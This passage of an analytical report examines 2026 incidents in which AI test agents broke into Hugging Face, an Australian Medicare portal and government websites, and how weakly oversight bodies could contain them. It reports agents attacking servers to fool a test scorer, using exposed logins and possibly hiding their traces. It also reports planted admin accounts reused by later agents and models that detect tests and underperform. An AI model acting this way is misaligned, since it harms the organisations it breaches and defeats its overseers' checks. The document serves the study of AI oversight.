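Each failure involved a different function. In May, the people who noticed didn't get the information to the people who would need it, as had happened at the FAA with MCAS. In June, staff noticed the activity and traced it to a source in their own network, but then made the wrong decision. In July, they made the right decision, but the repair was incomplete.

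OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. It also says that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI had improved that version with hindsight and it should therefore do well on this incident. The security team had also received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, neither of which prevented the attack.

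The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on the evening of Saturday 11 July (all times are UTC). Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's machines. They eventually ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of almost three a minute over four and a half days.

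### What the defenders managed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, when the AI models it uses to sort security alerts picked out a pattern that pointed to a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The recorded activity ended on the Monday, so the agents probably went undetected for about two days after they first ran commands on the company's servers, or about four days after their first recorded actions. The company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen passwords and told the police.

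The company also used AI to work out what had happened, which took hours instead of the usual days. It tried commercial models first, but their safeguards blocked the work because a request to analyse an attack looks a lot like a request for help with one. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI had turned off the agents' safeguards, so until the switch, rules meant to keep AI from helping attackers slowed down only the defenders.

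The intrusion spread over a weekend, and in two days the agents obtained most of their targets. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

It's also unclear how much Hugging Face did to stop the agents. OpenAI says that Hugging Face detected the activity and stopped it. But Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't establish. Some may have run out of time. Agents that kept going, or came back after the first repairs, would have been a harder test of Hugging Face's response.

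### How OpenAI found out that it was responsible

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it knew that an AI system was responsible but not which model it was or whose. Finding out took four more days and depended partly on luck.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's research systems. They had no reason yet to connect this with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already done so. While investigating the same incident, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

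Identifying the source took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers, even though Hugging Face kept good records and OpenAI was willing to share information. A criminal gang running the same kind of agents would not have contacted Hugging Face. Identification would probably also have taken longer if the agents hadn't gone on to attack OpenAI itself, because there would have been no alert on 19 July.

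Hugging Face also seems to have been slightly wrong at first about the agents' motive. Judging by their actions, it thought they had come to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning as well, concluded that most wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had got them, and they were looking for a way to fool it.

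OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had, and the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. Much of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no legitimate solution. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. A defender trying to predict which organisations had something worth stealing might not have thought of Hugging Face, because the agents attacked it only because they were mistaken about a scoring program.

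The investigation covered only about a week of activity, because OpenAI chose the period and excluded its own response. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Fortune (2026) points out that the review didn't cover the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the period ended. The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. These are reasons to be cautious about what the report leaves out, but they give less reason to doubt what it includes, since much of that is embarrassing for OpenAI.

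### American government websites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved improperly on American government websites. News reports tended to group these cases together, but Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* separates three kinds of behaviour that differ a lot in seriousness.

OpenAI's agents copied public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission websites. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that the company found no sign that the agents had used anyone's account, seen non-public information or changed anything.

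**Use of exposed credentials.** An agent found login details exposed on the internet and used them to get data from the Census Bureau. The data was public, but OpenAI acknowledged that the agent should not have used the login, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*. The incident did no damage, but it is the hardest of the three to detect because the login was valid.

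On 17 June, agents looking for school statistics sent more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department website and made a crude attempt to get round its defences. The attempt failed, and the department later found no effect on its website or databases.

The Education Department heard about the failed attack from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, on 25 September, 100 days after it happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). It would be harsh to call this a failure on the scale of Australia's, because public websites face crude attacks all the time, and a department that investigated every failed one would have little time for anything else. But a failed attempt can also be an early warning, and two days later an agent got into the Medicare portal.

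Transluce found the attempt without access to OpenAI's or the government's records. The agents had fetched pages through other websites, some of which kept public records. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the records of two of these sites and found another failed attack, on Library and Archives Canada. They also found agents probing the websites of the White House, several federal departments and agencies in five states. They saw no case of an agent obtaining information that wasn't already public.

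It was harder to identify whose agents these were, and the victims had even less evidence than Transluce. Transluce first said the agents behind the Education Department attack appeared to come from OpenAI. In the fuller report a few days later, it said it could not confidently attribute either failed attack to OpenAI, though the tactics were consistent with earlier activity by the company's agents.

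An earlier Transluce investigation had traced agent activity back to 6 March. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* describes failed attacks in late May on a New Mexico university's digital library and on Data USA, a site for public statistics. It also describes agents returning to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. The main website blocked them, so they downloaded a public file from a test version of the site.

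Another firm, Asymmetric Security, reported that OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 government and institutional websites and had deleted or hidden records of what they did. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the firm couldn't establish whether the agents were trying to avoid detection or just working within the limits of their test. If they were trying to avoid detection, that would be more serious than anything else they did on these sites.

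### Who noticed, and how quickly?

A human moderator of a dormant German wiki for software developers made one of the quicker detections. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages on the wiki on 24 May. The moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam, according to a timeline by Willison. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. Outside researchers worked out what had happened and published their findings in September.

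Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations, according to Information Age. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for cases involving Australian government systems and found none.

| Incident | Who noticed it or made it known | How long after it began |
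|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | About 2 days |
| German wiki | A moderator, who treated it as spam | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in its review of past runs | Up to 54 days |
| Education Department (failed attack) | Transluce | Up to 100 days |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | Anthropic, in a public disclosure | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

If a victim doesn't notice a breach, it enters the table only when somebody else finds the breach, which takes longer. We therefore can't conclude from the table that victims notice quickly and developers slowly, or work out what share of victims notice at all.

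In the AISI test that went wrong in July, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions, and one using GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple. AISI's job is to test such models, so it is about as well prepared as any public body, but Scientific American reports that the actions were more severe than the institute had anticipated.

### How the institutions did on the five functions

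| | Services Australia | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in the July incident | Education Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No | Yes, after about two days | Yes, but it missed the significance of early signs | No |
| Identify the source | No, OpenAI told it | Only that it was an AI system | Yes, on 20 July | No |
| Decide on a response | Yes, once it had confirmed the flaw | Yes | Wrongly on 27 June, rightly from 19 July | Not needed |
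| Act in time | No | Partly | No | Not needed, since the attack failed |
| Repair | Yes, but only after OpenAI's warning | Yes | Not on 5 July, more thoroughly later | Nothing to repair |

These scores are rough, and Services Australia's would look better if it had received the warning in June. It did the work of checking and repair reasonably well once it had something to work on. Hugging Face did better than the government agencies on noticing, although it had an advantage, because 17,600 actions are much easier to spot than an hour's visit to a statistics website. (It is also a technology company with its own AI tools.)

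None of the victims identified the developer without outside help. In two cases they learned it from OpenAI, and in the Education Department's case the developer's identity remained uncertain. Identifying the source therefore depended on the developer keeping records, searching them and being willing to admit responsibility. OpenAI did admit responsibility, but it took a month to do so in Australia, and Fortune reports evidence that its staff probably knew about the agents on the German wiki and shut them down without telling anyone outside the company.

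OpenAI had more information than anyone else, but it still needed time to stop its own model. It shut down its active ExploitGym tests soon after investigating the alert of 19 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July, nine days after identifying the cause, it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed. It took this long even though the work was on its own machines and nobody was trying to prevent the shutdown.

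### How many more are there?

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said its review was finding "a small number of cases" in which agents had used exposed logins on other services. By the time of the Australian inquiry, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The company was then spending over $500,000 a day on the review, which used about 7,000 specialised chips and OpenAI's own models to search about 50 million gigabytes of records.

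A hundred organisations is a small number for a review that covers billions of runs, and OpenAI says that most of the activity on government websites was ordinary research. But at that scale, even a very low rate can produce many incidents. If one run in 10 million caused an incident (an invented figure), two billion runs would cause 200.

Outsiders have also found cases that OpenAI hadn't made public. Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman wrote on 9 September that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate without permission. They describe this as closer to spam than to hacking, so it is stronger evidence that OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete than that its agents are dangerous.

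Comparing two independent searches could give a rough estimate of how many incidents remain unfound. Suppose OpenAI's review has found 100 incidents and outside researchers have independently found 20. If 10 of those 20 are also among OpenAI's 100, then OpenAI has found about half of all incidents, and the total is probably about 200. If all 20 are, there are probably few left to find. The estimate would probably be too low, because outsiders can only find agents that leave public traces, and OpenAI is likely to find those more easily too.

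### How serious was it?

The Medicare web portal that an OpenAI agent hacked in Australia was an old system, separate from the one that handles Medicare itself, and it held statistics rather than patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government plans to move the data to a newer and better-protected site. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare. Neither OpenAI nor Transluce has shown that an agent broke into a well-defended government system.

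That is some evidence that better defences work, but not strong evidence, because an agent looking for medical spending data has no reason to keep attacking a difficult target when there is an easier one nearby. Old systems are also common in government, as the count of 319 in Britain suggests. Agents also got administrator access at Hugging Face and OpenAI, so the problem isn't limited to forgotten statistics portals.

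The agents in the July attack were also running without many of the usual safeguards. In OpenAI's later tests on ExploitGym, giving a model the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Even without those safeguards, some agents found the message board, judged what the others were doing to be unethical and left. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board never joined the attack, though many of them may just have finished before it began.

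Perhaps the most important mitigating fact is that the agents weren't trying to stay free. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the METR and Redwood investigation, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, despite their efforts to deceive the scorer. They also coordinated openly on a message board inside OpenAI's network, where investigators could later read tens of thousands of their messages, whereas agents trying to escape would presumably have been more careful.

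Agents can be hard to remove even when none of them is trying to survive. OpenAI's staff found 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. On 19 July, agents running on a different model came across material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain the control those agents had lost.

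## Do the bodies that oversee AI have the means to do so?

Some governments have bodies whose job is to test or regulate advanced AI, which was not the job of Services Australia or the other organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026. Supervising one developer is easier than supervising thousands of agents that have already left its network. The table shows the main bodies and what they could do in late 2026.

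| Body | Resources | Legal powers over developers | Access to models before release | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | None | If the developer agrees | None |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | About $80 million a year, more than 100 technical staff | None | If the developer agrees | None |
| EU AI Office | About 125 staff in 2025, paid from the European Commission's budget | Since August 2026: demand information and access, order a model's withdrawal, impose fines | No power to approve models first | Could not impose fines until August 2026 |
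| California's emergency office and attorney general | Existing state offices | Since January 2026: require safety plans and incident reports, seek fines | None | Sued OpenAI in November 2026 |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | A new office within the department | From January 2027: require safety plans and incident reports | None | None |

The two bodies that specialise in testing models have no legal power over the companies that make them. The others have legal powers, but none can keep a new model off the market until its developer shows it is safe, as the FDA can with a drug.

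### The American and British testers

The American centre started as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump has told officials to call AI "super intelligence".

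ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. OpenAI's search of its own records for misbehaving agents, at more than $500,000 a day, would use up the centre's annual budget in under three weeks. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The centre also lacks stable leadership. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of getting it, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why.

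Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. In October the administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics worry that politicians will alter or suppress the centre's findings. The move could also help by bringing the people who discover a danger closer to the people who can act on it. But the centre publishes too little for outsiders to tell whether politicians are interfering with its findings or acting on them.

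In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Passing the bill would make it harder for one administration to dismantle the centre.

AISI is much better off, but it has no statutory basis either, as a minister set it up in 2023. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that it can't make a developer disclose anything, change a model or hold back a release. If AISI finds a danger, it can warn the developer and ministers, but somebody else has to decide what to do and act.

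### Which powers are in force?

The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to require developers of general-purpose models to provide information and give it access to their models for evaluation. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

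The EU has postponed its rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but Rost notes that 14 of the 27 member states had not named one by the deadline. The delay matters less for containment than it seems to, because the high-risk rules mostly cover how people use AI, not agents that leave their developer's network.

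The EU's AI Act leaves a bigger gap by largely exempting research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal came from OpenAI's training and test runs. A body that checks models at release would have acted too late to prevent incidents like these, however good its checks were.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. As signed, the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So a developer might not have to report an agent that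 breaks into a statistics portal but hurts nobody.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A month before the suit, TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* noted that no developer had yet faced punishment for failing to contain its agents.

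If each of the 80 incidents counted as a violation of SB 53 and a court imposed the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would owe $80 million, about what it would spend in 160 days on its review of past runs. The state can also sue under other laws, which carry other penalties. The lawsuit may still make developers more careful, but it came four months after the attack, too late to contain those agents.

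New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. That limit is much shorter than the 29 days OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after logging it. But in both states the developer reports to the state government, which then has to warn the victim.

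Many state powers over AI have little to do with containment. Illinois's Department of Human Rights, for example, can act against employers whose AI tools discriminate. According to TechRadar, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is likely to include rules on reporting AI incidents.

It is less clear what American developers must tell the federal government. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department hadn't processed any of them, and the model hadn't broken into anything.

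The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had created less than a week earlier, told AI companies that they must report such incidents and repair the damage, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that the announcement set no penalty and didn't explain how anyone would enforce it. The government normally needs a law to authorize an order that binds private companies. Eight days later the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, gave the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that the rule wasn't settled. Its recommendations are due in early February 2027.

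### Oversight by permission

The rest of American federal oversight is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to submit new models for a 30-day safety review. The reporters Sanger and Volz describe it as full of loopholes, and it doesn't cover open models, which anyone can download and modify.

The government has also kept the rules of the review private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish them. Keeping test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. It's harder to see why the public shouldn't know who has to submit what, or what happens if a model does badly.

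On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. ABC News reports that his administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance. A company that wants government contracts might still hesitate to break a promise to the president.

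Developers can also rewrite their own promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will have as its models become more dangerous. Rost notes that outside observers thought Anthropic weakened several commitments when it revised the policy in May 2025, and that nobody outside the company had the power to object. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A promise may matter most when keeping it becomes expensive, which is also when a developer is most tempted to revise it.

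Some pledges have become stronger, however. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. By December, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI had announced that it was allowing "at least some form" of this. Evaluators inside a company could watch models during training and internal testing, stages that the EU's rules mostly leave out, though they would still be there at the company's invitation.

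### How AISI nearly lost its access

In September 2026, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged to a parliamentary committee that AISI hadn't had access to Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because only certain American organisations could use it.

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could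 withhold new AI models*.

The request was understandable. If a new model can break into well-defended networks, a government has reason to check its own before anyone else, even an ally, gets the model.

It also didn't last long. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan likewise said Britain had worked with the White House to keep AISI's pre-release access to models. AISI's December results on GPT-6.2 Astra fit this account, because AISI ran the model without its usual safeguards, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's help.

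The known harm was that AISI missed one model. But AISI is the best funded body of its kind in the world, and a foreign government could interrupt its work just by asking two companies for a favour. British ministers had no legal power to restore its access, so they had to negotiate.

### What is a good test result worth?

A tester with full access to a model must still account for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and adjusted their behaviour. The effect resembles the Volkswagen software that changed how cars ran during emissions tests, except that nobody has to program a model to do this.

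An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose one new model in ten would misbehave seriously in real use, and a test catches 90% of those models and never fails a safe one. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is bad from 10% to about 1%. But if a bad model recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test catches only 18% of bad models (0.9 × 0.2), and a pass lowers the chance to only about 8%.

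Running the test many times would solve the problem if models recognised it at random. A test with an 18% chance of catching a bad model on each run would have about a 98% chance of catching it over 20 independent runs. But if a model recognises a test by a giveaway such as a company that obviously doesn't exist, it will probably recognise it every time. The testers would then need more realistic tests, because repeating the old ones would mostly give them false confidence.

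Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for tests of what a model can do than for tests of how it tends to behave. A model can't fake an ability it lacks, unless it cheats, so AISI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy still stands. A low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence that a model can't do it, because the model may have done worse than it could. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

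Testers can check for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, by reading the model's written reasoning. If it wrote that it was probably in a test, they know to discount its good behaviour. This works only if the model is monitorable, meaning that people can tell from its reasoning what it is doing and why. OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, so testers may no longer know which of its results to discount.

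It also weakens the obvious alternative to testing, which is to monitor the model in real use, much as researchers tested Volkswagen's cars on the road. A monitor that can't understand an AI agent's reasoning has to judge the agent by its actions alone. Hugging Face judged its attackers this way and got their motive slightly wrong.

Some people propose an international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't secretly making nuclear weapons. Rost argues that the comparison fails because an AI system's abilities are harder to measure. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, and they don't have to be as capable as the people they inspect. Nobody can count an AI system's abilities like this, and although a test can show that a system has an ability, it can't prove that the system lacks it.

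### Rost's ratings of six arrangements

Rost compared six ways of overseeing a technology, which he chose before rating them. He asked the same six questions about each:

- Do its decisions come with reasons that the people affected could accept (legitimacy)?
- Can an independent body demand information and an explanation, and impose consequences (accountability)?
- Can outsiders correct or halt the system (corrigibility)?
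- Can the people affected challenge decisions (non-domination)?
- Does the right level of government have the authority (subsidiarity)?
- Would the arrangement survive the failure of one of its parts (resilience)?

He rated each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. The table runs roughly from the least to the most capable AI systems, apart from the IAEA, which is included only for comparison. Ratings for corrigibility are listed separately because corrigibility is closest to containment.

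| Arrangement | Strained or failing, out of six | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| Software that advises American courts on sentencing | 3 | Adequate |
| The FDA's regulation of medical devices that use AI | 1 | Strong |
| The EU AI Act | 3 | Adequate |
| The IAEA's nuclear inspections | 2 | Strained |
| AISI | 4 | Failing |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | 6 | Strained |

The FDA is under the least strain. It can refuse to approve a device or can recall one later, and it collects reports of harm in a public database. It can also agree in advance which changes a manufacturer may make without another review, which suits software that keeps changing. Rost thinks safety policies for frontier AI could work in a similar way, with an outside review whenever a developer goes beyond the agreed limits. He marks the FDA down only for resilience, partly because it has lost about 15% of its workforce.

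The FDA also oversees AI that is easier to regulate. About three quarters of the 1,250 or more AI devices it has authorised are for radiology, and most are narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess. It hadn't authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind of system that AISI tests. Its rating shows that a well-designed regulator can oversee narrow AI, but not that the same design would work for an agent that adapts.

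Rost acknowledges that he made all the ratings himself, using his own framework, and that he runs an organisation that studies how to govern AI systems more capable than their overseers. The most capable systems also have the weakest arrangements, so the ratings can't show whether capability or weak arrangements cause the strain. Without the voluntary commitments, the counts for the AI arrangements are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which show no clear trend. Ordering the arrangements by age would fit the ratings about as well. He offers his conclusions as hypotheses for other raters to test.

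AISI gets a failing rating on corrigibility because it can't halt a model, but nobody gave it that power. The voluntary commitments rate slightly better because developers can correct their own models. The rating fairly describes British oversight, but it is little evidence of how well AISI does the job it has.

Rost's most useful observation may be that stopping a system doesn't require understanding it. A government could therefore improve corrigibility just by giving an official the authority to order a shutdown. That would deal with the third of the five functions of containment, deciding on a response, though the official would still need evidence of when to use that authority. Emergency powers raise separate problems.

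### What the new bodies have achieved

Despite the powers it lacks, the American centre has gained access to most of the leading American developers by consent. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards or none, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings, which few private evaluators can offer.

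NIST, the centre's parent institute, also credits the agreements with "voluntary product improvements", but doesn't list any, so it's hard to tell how much difference they made. A more visible result is DualChem, a test that helps government agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. Scale AI published it in October 2026 as the first product of its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

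AISI has produced more public work. Its testing software, Inspect, is free, so others could keep using it even if a minister closed the institute. Its cyber ranges test what new models can do, which provides evidence that doesn't come from the companies selling them. AISI also published a report on one of its own tests that went wrong in July 2026. An institution that reports its own mistakes is easier to trust on other matters, though this mistake was a failure of containment.

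These bodies are young, which is a reasonable excuse for some of their weaknesses. The FDA dates its origins to 1906, but for more than 30 years it couldn't require companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Congress gave it that power in 1938, the year after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people.

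## Could governments stop an AI system that had escaped its developer's control?

OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, but the models behind them kept running on OpenAI's machines, so the company could stop them by ending its tests. A government would have a harder job if copies of a model were running on computers that its developer didn't control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no red button exists, because powerful AI systems run across many computers, although President Trump has said that we "always have something to stop them".

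### One escaped copy or a thousand?

If an AI system spreads no further than one company's servers, ordinary incident response may be enough. Staff can disconnect the affected machines, change passwords and restore from backups. Developers are also building faster ways to stop agents on their own systems. Axios reports that OpenAI's new procedure requires staff who receive a serious alert to pause the agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, has built an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the logins an agent needs. All these measures work through machines or accounts that someone still controls.

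If an escaped system has copies running in many countries, the authorities have to find nearly all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and the authorities have a 99% chance of removing each one. About ten would survive, and the chance of removing all 1,000 is less than one in 20,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). If the survivors then doubled in number every day, there would be 1,000 again within a week.

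Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort such events by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard they are to interrupt). They placed 12 scenarios from earlier writing on these two scales and derived three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. It does less economic damage than the US government requires for a national-level event.
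- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage. Containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction.

The breaches of 2026 look like deviations. Governments can do nothing about strict loss of control once it has happened, so emergency plans matter mainly for handling bounded loss of control and for keeping deviations from becoming that serious. The same escape could remain a deviation or become a bounded loss of control, depending on how quickly somebody responds.

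*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that the right response also depends on the cause. If many AI systems fall into a harmful spiral that none of them is aiming for, automatic circuit breakers may stop it, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. A system that works against its overseers may adapt to a fixed circuit breaker, so people have to escalate their response step by step. They also have to remove the system's remaining copies before turning everything back on, because a dormant copy could restart the crisis.

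### Fifty people in a simulated crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which RAND, an American research organisation, presented a very bad case to people who might have to deal with one. RAND ran the exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had held the most senior posts. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

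In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The committee has to advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack. In the second half, set a week later, the committee learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computers worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

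Participants had most trouble with attribution, because each possible culprit called for a different response:

- If China had done it, this was an act of war, and the United States should act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, the United States would want a broad coalition that included China.
- If it was a rogue AI system, the United States had to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

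A committee that guessed wrong could mobilise against the country whose help it needed most.

Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they doubted that the government could shut down the right machines. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They would also have needed quick help from the companies that make and run the systems, some of them abroad. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communication networks needed for a coordinated response.

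An exercise like this is good at showing which questions nobody can answer and which tools are missing, but it can't show how likely the crisis is or how well a real committee would do. RAND invented the attack, so when participants said that an effective response might be nearly impossible, they were largely reacting to how far the agents had spread in the story. RAND also withheld the culprit's identity, which was bound to make attribution seem important. The conflict between the responses is better evidence, because it would exist in a real crisis too.

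Participants had no time to prepare, and two thirds of them were analysts. A real committee would have large staffs and intelligence agencies working for it. But the story also made their task easier by revealing the answer after a week, whereas identifying the source of the Hugging Face attack took nine days.

### What would count as a warning?

With enough warning, a government could settle some of these questions before the crisis. But another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control, that developers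 rehearse how to escalate an alarm, and that governments protect whistleblowers and consider requiring developers to report incidents.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts list the things they would expect to see before the danger arrives, then watch for them. The seven indicators for AI are:

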